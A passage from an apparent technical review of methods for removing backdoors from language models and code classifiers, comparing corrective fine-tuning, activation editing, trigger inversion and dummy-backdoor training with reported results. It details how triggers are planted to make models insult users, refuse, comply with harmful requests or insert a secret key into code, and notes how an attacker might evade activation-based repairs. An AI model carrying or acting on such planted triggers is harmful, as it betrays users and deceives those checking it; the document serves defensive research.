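| Insult, BadMagic | 100 / 100 | 22.5 / 3.5 | 0 / 1.0 | 1.5 / 10.5 | 15.0 / 2.0 | 3.0 / 2.0 |
| Insult, year | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0 | 0.5 / 1.0 |
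| Refusal, BadMagic | 100 / 97.5 | 100 / 92.0 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 24.5 / 92.5 | 96.5 / 54.5 | 0 / 11.5 |
| Refusal, year | 100 / 99.0 | 100 / 99.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 1.5 / 93.5 | 71.5 / 3.0 | 6.5 / 15.5 |
| Secret key, BadMagic | 98.5 / 99.0 | 98.0 / 98.5 | 84.0 / 85.5 | 2.5 / 95.5 | 29.5 / 74.0 | 0 / 0 |
| Secret key, year | 98.5 / 99.0 | 95.0 / 99.0 | 91.5 / 90.0 | 0 / 87.0 | 12.5 / 33.0 | 0 / 0 |
| Mean | 99.5 / 99.1 | 69.3 / 65.4 | 29.4 / 29.6 | 5.0 / 63.3 | 37.6 / 27.8 | 1.7 / 5.0 |

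OSFT reduced the insult and refusal backdoors to between 0% and 1% but left the code backdoor at 84% or more, so its mean of about 29% is not close to any individual result.

The true rates behind these low attack success rates may be zero. Kim and colleagues counted a reply as a success for the attacker if it contained any of several keywords, including "negative" for the insult and "sorry" for the refusal, so a harmless answer could count. After OSFT, 0% to 1% of replies to prompts *without* the trigger also matched, so by this measure the trigger no longer made any difference.

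Clean fine-tuning completely removed the year-triggered insult in both models, although Li and colleagues found that it had little effect on a very similar backdoor. One possible reason for the difference is that Kim and colleagues planted the insult with only 1,000 examples, which may have left a shallower backdoor. They used a larger and more varied set to plant the refusal backdoor, on which clean fine-tuning had no effect.

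### Why OSFT failed on code

The choice of corrective prompts is the most likely reason. Kim and colleagues built the code backdoor to activate only when a prompt contained both the trigger and a request for code. They planted it with 2,000 examples, 800 of them poisoned. The 1,200 clean ones included requests on other subjects that contained the trigger and received normal answers, so the poisoned models had already learned to answer triggered general instructions properly. OSFT put the trigger into 100 Alpaca prompts, which are mostly general instructions, so it had almost nothing to correct.

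If this account is right, OSFT should have done about as well as clean fine-tuning. It did only slightly better (84% to 91.5%, against 95% to 99%), and a few coding tasks among the Alpaca prompts might explain the difference. The account also fits the successes, because the insult and refusal backdoors work on general instructions and so the same 100 prompts activated them. Li and colleagues' switch from Alpaca to OpenOrca caused no trouble for the same reason.

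The position of the planted line probably made things worse, because the key appears inside the code, wherever such a line would look natural. An answer to a general question never reaches a point where the model would either write the key or continue without it.

The code backdoor may still resist corrective training whatever prompts are used. CROW and BD-VAX greatly weakened it in Gemma with Alpaca examples alone, so unsuitable prompts do not make a repair impossible, although both methods did much worse on Qwen. Repeating OSFT with 100 triggered coding requests and plain code as the answers would help test this, but Kim and colleagues do not report such a run. It would probably do much better than 84%, but that is not an established result.

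The comparison with NEEDLE is uneven for the same reason, because NEEDLE did get coding prompts for the code backdoor. On the four insult and refusal backdoors, OSFT's average ASR was 0.3% for Gemma and 0.5% for Qwen, while NEEDLE's was 2.5% and 7.5%. NEEDLE has a lower overall mean only because of the code backdoor.

For the coding assistant, this means testing where the trigger works before writing any corrective examples, because training on a hundred general questions with "marmalade turbine" added might not stop the model from writing the heron comment.

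### Editing the weights instead

NEEDLE works on the model's internal activity. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a vector, a list of numbers that passes from layer to layer. Kim and colleagues took 100 prompts with and without the trigger and averaged this vector over the response tokens for each set. They then took the difference between the two averages, removed any part that lay along the average without the trigger, and scaled the result to length 1. This gave a backdoor direction *b* for each layer.

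Let *W* be a matrix through which a layer writes to the vector. The simplest edit is

W′ = W − b bᵀW

which makes bᵀW′ equal to zero, so that the matrix can no longer write anything along *b*, whatever the input.

The directions seem specific to the planted behaviour. When Kim and colleagues translated them into the nearest words, they got "stupid" and "idiot" for the insult backdoor, and "KEY" and "SECRET" for the code backdoor. Fragments of the trigger, such as "MAGIC", also appeared.

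The simple edit has a serious side effect, because the backdoor direction overlaps with the directions a model uses to refuse harmful requests. In Gemma with the BadMagic insult, deleting *b* cut ASR to 5.5% but raised the share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer by 14 percentage points. NEEDLE therefore estimates four refusal directions from 100 pairs of refused and answered harmful requests. If *R* is the matrix whose columns are these four directions, the part of *b* that lies outside them is u = b − RRᵀb, and the edit becomes

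W′ = W − u (bᵀW) / ‖u‖²

This still makes bᵀW′ zero, because bᵀu equals ‖u‖². The matrix also writes the same amount along every refusal direction as before (RᵀW′ = RᵀW), because *u* is perpendicular to all of them. NEEDLE applies the edit to layers 12 to 34 in order. After each layer, it fits a small regression to correct any change in refusal activity that earlier edits caused.

With these protections, harmful answers increased by 5.8 points and ASR was 3.0%. When only one refusal direction was protected instead of four, harmful answers increased by 11.6 points. Editing all the layers removed the backdoor completely but lowered the model's capability test scores by 4%, compared with 0.2% for editing the standard range of layers.

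NEEDLE did worst on the backdoor whose planted behaviour is a refusal. In Qwen, the cosine similarity between this backdoor's direction and the four refusal directions was 0.86, compared with 0.17 for the code backdoor. A value of 1 would mean that the backdoor direction lies entirely within their span. Protecting refusal therefore also protects part of the backdoor, and 11.5% and 15.5% of triggered prompts still produced the apology, compared with 1.5% or fewer of ordinary prompts.

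The method also worked on the larger 12-billion-parameter Gemma-3-12B-IT, where ASR fell from 100% to 0.5%. Most of the attacks changed only a small set of added weights, so Kim and colleagues also planted the insult by training all the weights of the two smaller models. NEEDLE then reduced ASR to 5% in the smaller Gemma and 2% in Qwen. These three tests covered only the insult with the BadMagic trigger and did not include OSFT.

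An attacker who expects this kind of edit may be able to prepare for it. The LessWrong forum post *can we find whether models have been backdoored* describes backdoors trained to produce the same internal activity on poisoned inputs as a clean model would. If the triggered and ordinary averages are nearly the same at some layer, their difference gives no useful direction there. Corrective training does not need such a direction, so this trick would not obviously defeat it. Neither Kim and colleagues nor the post reports testing NEEDLE on such a model.

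### Side effects on capability and refusal

The next table shows the three side effects Kim and colleagues measured, averaged over the six backdoors (Gemma / Qwen). Capability loss is the relative fall in scores on standard tests, so a negative figure means scores improved. The change in harmful answers is in percentage points, measured on 749 harmful requests.

KL divergence measures how much a repair changed ordinary answers. For each token of a response to a prompt without the trigger, it compares the probabilities *p* that the poisoned model gives to every possible next token *v* with the probabilities *p′* after the repair:

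KL = Σ p(v) · log [ p(v) / p′(v) ]

It is zero if the repair changed nothing.

| Repair | Capability loss (%) | Change in harmful answers | KL per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning | −0.8 / −2.0 | +1.4 / −2.4 | 0.54 / 0.57 |
| OSFT | −0.7 / −1.9 | +6.0 / +3.4 | 0.50 / 0.55 |
| CROW | 14.8 / 4.5 | +19.8 / +3.6 | 0.64 / 0.38 |
| BD-VAX | −1.6 / −3.9 | +6.5 / +1.4 | 0.73 / 0.69 |
| NEEDLE | 0.5 / 0.7 | +4.0 / −3.7 | 0.03 / 0.11 |

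CROW's low ASR on Gemma came at a high price, with nearly 15% of its capability gone and a large rise in harmful answers.

NEEDLE changed ordinary answers far less than OSFT did. However, clean fine-tuning on the same 100 Alpaca answers changed them as much as OSFT did, so OSFT's shift seems to come from learning Alpaca's answers rather than from correcting the trigger. Training on the suspect model's own answers would probably cause a smaller shift, though Kim and colleagues did not try this.

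Some losses don't show up in the capability averages. On the models with the code backdoor, OSFT lowered scores on a school maths test by 4 to 8 points while scores for following instructions rose. Clean fine-tuning had a similar effect, so the Alpaca answers are again the likely cause. A company that repairs a coding assistant should check scores on the individual tests that matter to its users, not only the average.

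Refusal of harmful requests weakened most in models whose planted behaviour was a refusal. Before the repair, these models gave harmful answers to between 1% and 7% of harmful requests, and after OSFT they did so for between 19% and 23%. Clean fine-tuning raised the rate by only 2 to 8 percentage points, so most of the increase came from the corrective examples. These trained the model to comply where it had been refusing, and it apparently began to comply with requests it should refuse as well. NEEDLE raised the rate by 2 to 9 points on the same models.

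A defender could try adding harmful requests, with and without the trigger, to the training mix, each answered with a proper refusal. The mix would then train the model to answer harmless requests that contain the trigger but still refuse harmful ones. The OSFT runs included no such examples, and adding them may improve the results with little extra effort.

Harmful answers from the Qwen models fell by an average of 3.7 points with NEEDLE, but only because of one model, the one with the year-triggered insult, whose rate dropped from 57% to 28% for no clear reason. Across the other five models, the rate rose by an average of 1.2 points.

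All these changes are measured against the poisoned model, which may already be damaged. Before any repair, Gemma with the insult backdoors gave harmful answers to 48% and 64% of harmful requests, compared with about 23% for Gemma with the code backdoors, so the insult training had probably weakened its refusals. After NEEDLE, the two insult figures were 53% and 67%. OSFT left the first at 48% but cut the second to 43%. In that second case, the larger change from the poisoned model was an improvement, and a low KL divergence partly reflects damage that the repair preserved. A defender who has the original model from before the poisoning should also compare the repaired model with that.

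## Reconstructing a missing trigger or missing clean data

Suppose users have complained about the heron comment, but nobody knows that "marmalade turbine" causes it. Without the phrase, the company cannot write corrective examples. It can try to recover the phrase from the model, or train against something that affects the model in the same way. If it also lacks clean examples, it can try to rebuild them from the model.

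### Searching for a trigger in images

Trigger inversion treats the search as an optimisation problem. Neural Cleanse, the image defence described above, takes each label *t* in turn and looks for the smallest change that makes images of other classes come out as *t*. A mask *m* sets how much of each pixel to replace, and *d* holds the replacement colours. The search minimises

average over x of loss( f((1 − m)·x + m·d), t ) + λ · Σ|m|

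where *f* is the classifier. The first term falls as more images receive the label *t*. The second penalises large masks, since otherwise the search could simply replace every image with a picture of *t*.

A backdoor is a shortcut to the attacker's label, so this label should need an unusually small mask. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes the final test, which compares the mask sizes of all labels. The test divides the difference between each mask's size and the median size by 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a single outlier hardly affects.

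The search gets slower as the number of labels grows, and it assumes that the trigger works on images of any class, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out. It also works less well for large triggers, which is unsurprising because the search penalizes large masks.

Later methods changed both how the trigger is found and how the model is repaired. BAERASER, which the survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes, reconstructs the trigger with a generator and then uses gradient ascent to make the model unlearn it. A penalty that changes during training limits how much accuracy the model loses.

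### Why words are harder

Pixel values vary continuously, so the gradient can be used to improve a candidate trigger in small steps. This doesn't work for text triggers because tokens are discrete. Trying every phrase is also impractical, since a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows more than 3 quadrillion three-token phrases.

Many ordinary words also legitimately change a model's answer. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, fine-tuned FLAN-T5-small, a model of about 80 million parameters, to classify film reviews. They poisoned it so that the phrase "Tell me seriously." made it classify negative reviews as positive. When they ranked about 30,000 tokens by how strongly each pushed the model towards "positive", words such as "Effective" and "adept" ranked highest, while the trigger word "seriously" ranked 830th.

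Reconstructing a trigger is harder for chat models because they have no short list of labels to try. Most text methods therefore treat the model as a classifier or require the defender to supply the bad output.

### Greedy search with an implicit blacklist

The same group at Penn State University had proposed a way round the misleading words a year earlier. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, gave each candidate phrase *z* the score

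L(z) = M(z) + λ · K(z)

and looked for the lowest total. M is the probability of the correct label minus that of the attacker's label when *z* is added to an input, averaged over clean inputs from the other classes. K is the average similarity between the model's internal activity on *z* and its activity on genuine examples of the attacker's label. A word like "magnificent" lowers M but raises K, because it resembles a real positive review. The penalty therefore acts as an implicit blacklist that nobody has to write.

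The search ranks single tokens, keeps the best 20, and adds a token to each in every possible order. It then keeps the best 20 again and stops at three tokens. In five poisoned copies of FLAN-T5-small, "seriously" always ranked among the top five single tokens. The full phrase ranked first in one model and second in another, the only two for which the paper lists three-token results. The search got some help from a blacklist of about 3,000 tokens per label, which the researchers built using the model from before the poisoning.

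The 2026 work changed the penalty to compare the internal shift a candidate causes with the direction from one class to the other. This moved "seriously" from 830th place to second and "Effective" from first to 2,354th.

Both papers are about finding triggers in classifiers, not repairing the classifiers. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026), by the same group, extends the search to models that write summaries. These models, which had 0.6 to 12 billion parameters, were backdoored to write summaries several times longer than the user requested. The group reports that the search recovered the trigger and that using it to unlearn the behaviour was effective.

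### EliBadCode

Code has strict rules that narrow the search for a trigger. In *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) use these rules in EliBadCode, a method that looks for triggers hidden in the names of functions and variables.

1. It discards every token that could not legally form part of a name. For Java, this cut the vocabulary of one model from 50,265 tokens to 15,838.
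2. It hides each name in a code sample in turn and measures how much the model's loss changes. It places the candidate trigger where the change is smallest, because almost any odd text can alter the prediction at a sensitive position.
3. It starts from five random tokens and uses the gradient to suggest replacements. It tries 64 of these in each round and keeps the best. It then drops any token that contributes little to the result.
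4. It inserts the recovered trigger into a fifth of a clean training set and fine-tunes only the model's last layer.

The paper's formula for the last step is gradient ascent on the attacker's label, but its experimental settings describe corrective examples with the correct labels. For a classifier with two labels, both methods push the model's predictions in the same direction.

Sun and colleagues tested three attacks on three tasks and three small models, including CodeBERT, which has about 125 million parameters. In defect detection, where the backdoor made the model pass faulty code as sound, the average attack success rate (ASR) for one attack fell from 99.76% to 2.64%. Clean fine-tuning on the same amount of data left it above 96%. The weakest classification results were against an attack that used computed perturbations as triggers, where ASR was still 14% to 16% on duplicate-code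 detection.

In code search, the backdoor raised malicious code from the middle of the results to about the top 10%, and the repair lowered it only to about the top 25%.

### A language model that proposes triggers

*BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to reconstruct the triggers of poisoned text classifiers. Its main attraction is that an instruction to a language model can describe a trigger such as "written in the style of the Bible", which a list of tokens cannot. The trigger generator is Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, and the poisoned classifier, or victim, is BERT-base, with about 110 million.

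The defender first needs to identify the attacker's target label. The model's confidence on poisoned examples tends to vary unusually widely early in training, so the method takes the 5% of training examples with the most variable confidence and picks their most common label. The generator then reads examples with that label and lists patterns that might be triggers.

Next, the generator applies its suggested pattern to examples with other labels. The victim classifies the rewritten texts, and its loss on the attacker's label is the reward signal, where a lower loss means a better trigger. The generator uses this feedback to revise its instructions. Zhang and colleagues call this reinforcement learning, but it changes only the prompt, not the generator's weights.

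In the worked example, the planted trigger was "cf". The generator first identified abbreviations like "cf" as apparently common in the suspect examples. A rewritten review without "cf" did not change the victim model's prediction, but putting "cf" at the front reversed it. The exchange used 3,607 tokens. Finally, the generator adds the pattern it found to the whole training set while keeping the existing labels, and the victim model trains on both the original and modified versions.

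The tests covered film-review sentiment, hate speech and news topics, with 20% of the training data poisoned. The abstract reports an average ASR reduction of 76.2%, but the results table shows the average falling from 93.3% to 14.3%, a drop of 79 percentage points, so one of these figures is probably wrong. The next-best defence left ASR at 28.0%.

Averaged over the three tasks, ASR fell from about 100% to 5% for a trigger sentence, from 93% to 15% for a rare word, from 85% to 19% for biblical style, and from 95% to 19% for a sentence structure. The last two results are impressive because a search over short phrases could not express such triggers. In the hate-speech test with a trigger sentence, removing the feedback raised ASR after the repair from 8% to 66%.

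Clean accuracy fell by about 3 points on average, but in the film-review test with the sentence-structure trigger it fell from 90.6% to 70.3%, which a company would probably not accept.

BadLLM-TG also needs the poisoned training set, which someone who has only downloaded the model does not have. A defender who has it could instead use the recovered pattern to find and delete the poisoned examples, then retrain. This might well work better, because BadLLM-TG's final training set still contains those examples with the attacker's labels. Zhang and colleagues do not report this comparison.

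### Training against a stand-in

The model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that can vary continuously. A defender can therefore search over embeddings by following the gradient, as in a search over pixels, and may not need readable words.

Li and colleagues, who developed OSFT, the corrective training described above, used this idea in a two-stage method called SANDE. The first stage places a few adjustable vectors, called a parrot prompt, in front of ordinary requests. With the model's weights fixed, it tunes these vectors *v* to minimise

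− average over x of log p(r | v, x)

where *r* is the planted response. The vectors thus learn to imitate the trigger's effect. The second stage fixes the vectors and applies OSFT, so the model learns to give the proper answer even when the parrot prompt is present.

The defender must know the planted response, or at least its first token, and the method assumes that the response comes at the start of the answer. The coding company would meet both conditions, because it has seen "# the heron approves" at the top of its code. The assumption would not hold if the planted response were a fake key in the middle of a program.

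SANDE reduced ASR from almost 100% to at most 0.34% on the same 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 4-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 models used in the OSFT tests. Knowing only the first token of the response worked about as well as knowing all of it. However, general-knowledge scores fell by 0.2 to 2.8 points with the full response and by 2.1 to 4.5 points with only the first token, compared with less than one point for OSFT with the true trigger. Using a learned imitation of the trigger seems to disturb more of the model than using the trigger itself.

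BEEAR requires a less exact description of the bad behaviour. Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, noticed that different triggers shifted a model's internal activity in a fairly uniform direction. They therefore search for one shift δ, which they add at the last five token positions in the ninth of 32 layers. The search minimises

average over x of [ loss(bad answer | x, δ) − loss(safe answer | x, δ) ]

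The method then trains the weights to give the safe answer despite δ, while training on ordinary examples to preserve general ability. It repeats the two steps, finding a new shift each time.

For backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests, the defender supplies harmful requests and uses refusals as the safe answers. The bad answer can be just the word "Sure". Zeng and colleagues tested seven such 7-billion-parameter models, and ASR fell from 83–99% to 0–9%. An eighth model wrote insecure code in 8 of 17 triggered tasks before the repair and in none afterwards. The defender had much more help in that test, because the bad answers came from held-out examples in the attacker's own dataset.

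Zeng and colleagues warn that BEEAR may fail if the defender's idea of bad behaviour differs greatly from the attacker's. A company that used BEEAR only to prevent harmful answers would have little reason to expect it to remove the heron comment.

### Rebuilding the clean data

Even with a trigger or a stand-in, the defender needs ordinary inputs to put it in. For an image classifier trained on private medical scans, these may be hard to get. Model inversion searches for inputs that the suspect model confidently assigns to a chosen class. It usually searches through the settings *u* of an image generator *G*, so that the results look realistic:

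minimise over u: loss( f(G(u)), y )

The classifier's own prediction provides the label *y*. Privacy researchers treat this technique as a threat because it can reveal what training data looked like, but here the defender wants that information.

An earlier attempt to combine model inversion with backdoor removal gave very limited results. In *Turning a Curse into a Blessing*, Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found that reconstructed images had to look like clean data and that the model's predictions for them had to be stable under small changes to the images and to the model's weights. Stability under weight changes makes sense as a requirement because a repair changes the weights. If the model assigns a reconstructed image to class *y* only under the exact original weights, that label may be unreliable once training begins.

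Their solution was a two-level optimisation that looks for images that are both realistic and stable. In simplified form, such a search minimises the loss under the worst small changes:

minimise over u: [ maximum over small δ and ω of loss( f with weights θ + ω, applied to G(u) + δ ; y ) ]

Here δ changes the image and ω changes the weights θ. Chen and colleagues report that repairs with these images worked at least as well as repairs with the same number of real clean images.

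The researchers found that images reconstructed with a pre-trained generator did not contain the suspect model's trigger, even though that model guided the reconstruction, and they offer a theoretical explanation. This finding does not extend to text that a language model writes itself. Backdoored language models often reproduce their poisoning data, including the trigger, and Microsoft's scanner relies on this. A company that asks its suspect assistant to invent ordinary coding requests should check them for "marmalade turbine", which is difficult if it doesn't know the phrase.

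### When an approximate trigger is good enough

All the trigger repairs above assume that training against an approximate trigger also fixes the model's response to the real one. This assumption is most likely to hold when the backdoor also responds to variations of its trigger. The triggers EliBadCode recovered were five or six edits away from the real ones, yet the repair worked.

This tolerance can extend to synonyms of the trigger. For their summarisation models, the Penn State researchers poisoned 2% of the requests for short summaries by changing the instruction to "Briefly summarize the above text" and supplying a long summary. Many other words for "briefly" also produced long summaries in Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Some did so in clean models too, but to a much smaller degree. A defender who recovered one of these synonyms would have a good starting point, though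 corrective examples should probably include several.

*Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) used a reconstructed trigger to test repairs on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Gradient ascent often removed the backdoor but greatly reduced clean accuracy. Subtracting the weight change associated with the reconstructed trigger worked better against three attacks, so the repair method matters as well as how closely the reconstructed trigger matches the original.

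The assumption fails when the search finds a shortcut other than the real trigger. Without its vocabulary filter, EliBadCode recovered the wrong trigger, and the real trigger's attack success rate (ASR) was still 100% after the repair. The company with the coding assistant would not see this failure directly, because it could test only the trigger it had recovered.

Such shortcuts are common in language models. In the Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023, contestants received poisoned Pythia models and the planted outputs, and had to recover the triggers. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that finding phrases that produced the outputs was much easier than finding the planted phrases. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence Variations* (2026), the best entries scored about 0.17 for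 overlap with the true triggers, while random guesses scored 0.14. The contest did not test repairs, but a model trained to ignore these accidental phrases might still respond to the planted ones.

Zeng and colleagues tested the assumption most directly. They compared BEEAR with a search for actual tokens, which always placed its candidate trigger at the end of the request. The real trigger was 12 tokens long and came at the end of the request in one Llama 2 model and at the start in another. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent.

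| Repair | Real trigger at the end | Real trigger at the start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.8 | 90.0 |
| Token search, 3 tokens | 41.7 | 87.5 |
| Token search, 12 tokens | 6.6 | 79.2 |
| BEEAR | 5.0 | 8.3 |

The token search worked well only when both the length and the position were right, and even then it took 22.7 hours, compared with about 0.1 hours for BEEAR. BEEAR probably did better because it works on an internal shift that both triggers share, rather than on the words that cause it.

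These results can be reconciled with *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, which fixes the position in its search because position hardly affected how well its backdoors worked. A real trigger can work almost anywhere even when a search at one position finds something else. In a code model studied by Sun and colleagues, the planted name "testo_init" worked at every position they tried, whereas an accidental shortcut worked only at some. A defender can therefore test a recovered phrase at different positions and suspect that it isn't the real trigger if it often fails.

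Repairing a model against the exact trigger may not be enough. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) constructed patterns that looked quite different from the training trigger but reliably activated the same backdoor. Defences that removed the training trigger often left the model vulnerable to these patterns. Like Zeng and colleagues, Abad and colleagues favour defences that act on the model's internal directions instead of on particular inputs.

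Triggers that are conditions rather than phrases are harder still to reconstruct. In MetaBackdoor, the trigger was an input of about 64 tokens or more, so adding a five-token candidate would activate the backdoor only in requests already just below that threshold. A long enough candidate would activate it whatever its wording, and corrective examples built on that candidate might teach the model to ignore the particular text rather than the length. BadLLM-TG's generator could in principle propose "make the text longer", and BEEAR might work if length causes the same kind of internal shift as a phrase, but neither paper tests a length trigger.

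## Planting a known backdoor and training it away

If the search for a trigger fails, the company can plant a backdoor with a trigger of its own, called a defensive backdoor. It fine-tunes the poisoned assistant so that requests containing "velvet anchor" also produce "# the heron approves". It then trains the model on corrective examples until the phrase has no effect. The company hopes that this also disables "marmalade turbine", the original trigger, which nobody has found.

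Without the planted backdoor, the corrective examples would have nothing to correct. Once "velvet anchor" produces the comment, training on those examples should weaken whatever part of the model writes it. If the attacker's trigger relies on the same part, that trigger should lose its effect too.

*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that an early version of this method, which plants known backdoors and then fine-tunes the model to recover, cut the average attack success rate (ASR) to 4.41% and lowered accuracy by less than 0.5%. Several groups studied the idea more closely in 2026, with more mixed results.

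### Eight backdoors in one model

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) first asked whether unlearning one backdoor weakens others in the same model. The researchers, from Inria, the French national computing research institute, and the technology company Thales, used six pre-trained models: Llama 3 at 1 and 8 billion parameters, Qwen3 at 1.7 and 8 billion, and Gaperon at 1 and 8 billion.

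The researchers studied eight backdoors. Two switched the output to French or German, two gave it a positive or negative tone, and two put it in upper or lower case. The last two produced the fixed sentences "MY NAME IS BOB" and "MY NAME IS ALICE". Each trigger was three unusual words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu" for French. They planted the backdoors by continuing pre-training for 50 steps of 1,024 text sequences each, with 1% of the sequences, or about 512, poisoned for each backdoor.

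Each repair targeted one backdoor and took 20 steps of 1,024 sequences, or 20,480 sequences in total. About 205 of them (1%) contained the trigger. The researchers made each of these by inserting the trigger 25 to 50 words into an ordinary web text and leaving the rest unchanged. The original continuation served as the proper answer, so nobody had to write one. The remaining sequences were unaltered web text.

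The repair used only 205 corrective examples, but at 4,096 tokens per sequence it processed about 84 million tokens in total, far more than fine-tuning on a few hundred short conversations would.

In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, training against the German trigger or either of the case triggers also suppressed the French backdoor. Most of these effects were mutual, so unlearning the French backdoor also weakened the case backdoors. A control run of 20 steps on the same kind of web text without any triggers left the backdoors as strong as before, which is good evidence that the 205 triggered sequences caused the effect.

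The fixed sentences were the exception in all the models. After a language, tone or case backdoor was removed, the Bob and Alice sentences still appeared almost every time, and removing one of the two did not reliably remove the other. Training against Bob or Alice, however, weakened some of the other backdoors. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence relies on a broader or more robust mechanism than a change of style does. Removing it would then disrupt components that other backdoors also need, while removing another backdoor would leave enough of the fixed sentence's mechanism intact for it to keep working. They did not test this explanation separately.

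The Gaperon models provide a more realistic case, because their developers had planted the French and German backdoors during the original pre-training. In the 8-billion-parameter version, removing either language backdoor removed the other. It also weakened the lower-case backdoor, which Bouger and colleagues had added much later, and removing the lower-case backdoor weakened the two older ones. This result is encouraging because a defender would also plant their backdoor later than the attacker's.

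The repairs had little effect on ability. Llama 3.1 scored 62.6 on a general-knowledge test before the repairs and between 62.1 and 62.7 after them. In other tests on this model, a higher learning rate or a larger share of triggered sequences made the repair spread further to other backdoors.

The researchers propose planting a new backdoor to remove an old one, but their experiments don't include the planting step. All eight backdoors were already in the model when the researchers removed one.

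### Comparing the changes inside the model

To explain which backdoors disappeared together, Bouger and colleagues measured how much each repair changed the model's internal activity. They took texts that ended with a given trigger and looked at every attention head and feed-forward block, the two kinds of component in each layer. For each component *c*, they computed

s_c = average over texts of distance( output of c before the repair, output of c after it )

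The values of s_c form a profile of how much each part of the model changed. The cross activation shift distance (CASD) compares the profiles of two repairs:

CASD = sum over c of | s_c(repair against another trigger) − s_c(repair against this trigger) |

Both profiles use texts containing this trigger. A low CASD means that training against the other trigger changed how the model processes this one about as much, and in the same places, as training against this one directly.

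For the French backdoor in Llama 3.1, the repairs that worked ended with a CASD below 300, while those that failed stayed higher. ASR stayed high until CASD fell below a certain point, then dropped sharply. The rank correlation between CASD and the remaining ASR was between 0.88 and 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models, and about 0.7 in the two Gaperon models.

These correlations probably exaggerate how well CASD predicts success, because each training step counts as a separate data point and both quantities fall as training proceeds in any run that works. CASD also measures how far a component's output moved but not the direction, so two different changes can have the same profile. A defender cannot use it to check a repair, because computing it requires the trigger, which the defender doesn't know, and a finished repair against that trigger.

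### Dummy backdoors

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* tests the full procedure, including planting the known backdoor. The researchers, at the Japanese telecoms company NTT and Tohoku University, mainly studied backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. They assumed the defender knows the attacker's goal but not the trigger.

They first checked whether different triggers affect the model in similar ways. If h(x) is the model's internal activity at some layer for a request *x*, the trigger-activated change for a trigger *t* is

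TAC(t) = average over x of [ h(x with t) − h(x) ]

Unlike CASD, this keeps the direction of the change. The researchers compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions. From the middle layers onwards, two triggers of the same type, such as two writing styles, had a similarity of 0.8 to 1.0. Triggers of different types, such as an inserted word and a writing style, reached 0.6 to 0.8. The similarity was often much lower in the early layers.

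The repair of a finished model then has two steps:

1. Plant the dummy backdoor with 200 harmful requests that contain the word "BadMagic" and receive harmful answers. Harmful requests without the word receive refusals, so that the model does not become compliant in general.
2. Remove it with 200 harmful requests that contain "BadMagic" and receive refusals.

A company that still controls its own training can instead add the dummy examples to the suspect data, so that only the removal is a separate step.

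The unknown triggers were a random string of letters, a Shakespearean style and a particular sentence structure. Across finished Llama, Qwen and Mistral models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, ASR fell from 55–93% to 0–7%. The next table compares several repairs of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 by the percentage of 99 triggered harmful requests that the model did not refuse.

| Repair | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure |
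|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8 | 92.9 | 77.8 |
| Refusals without any trigger | 57.6 | 87.9 | 24.2 |
| CROW | 75.8 | 90.9 | 76.8 |
| BEEAR | 8.1 | 58.6 | 16.2 |
| Dummy backdoor | 1.0 | 7.1 | 2.0 |

The second row is the most important because it shows that ordinary refusal training was not enough. BEEAR came closest on the random string but cut the model's helpfulness score from 5.30 to 1.59 out of 10. With the dummy backdoor, the score was 5.44. On Mistral, however, the dummy backdoor method lowered helpfulness from about 4.6 to between 4.0 and 4.2.

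The researchers planted three unknown backdoors in the same model, and training away one dummy backdoor reduced the ASR of each to about 4% or less. They also report large reductions in Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, which are bigger than most models in this literature.

When the dummy trigger produced an insult and the unknown one produced harmful compliance, removing the dummy backdoor barely reduced the unknown backdoor's ASR. An insult dummy did work against insult backdoors in Mistral, where ASR fell from at least 96% to 3% or less. The defender therefore needs a rough idea of the hidden behaviour, which is often unknown.

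### Using planted backdoors to find the damage

BD-VAX, one of the methods in Kim and colleagues' comparison, uses planted backdoors differently. Jianwei Li and Jung-Eun Kim proposed it in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors Without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (2026). According to *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, the defender builds several synthetic backdoors, looks for channels in the feed-forward blocks whose weights change in a consistent direction each time, and then suppresses those channels in the suspect model.

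Planting several backdoors should be more informative than planting one. A single backdoor changes weights related to its own trigger, response and training examples, so changes that recur across many backdoors are more likely to belong to a mechanism the backdoors share. However, BD-VAX had uneven results in Kim and colleagues' tests.

*Plato's Form* (2026) develops a similar idea into a service. Its method, ProtoPurify, builds a reusable prototype of a backdoor from pairs of clean and backdoored models. It then finds the layers of a suspect model that align with the prototype and suppresses only the matching parts. On two instruction-tuned models, it balanced backdoor removal and usefulness better than six other defences. It also left the performance of clean models intact, which matters because defenders often treat a model on suspicion alone.

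### What happened in tool-using agents

The largest set of backdoor-planting experiments is on agents and appears in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026), from the software company ServiceNow and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. The experiments used only one model, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B, which handled files, email and bank accounts in a simulated environment.

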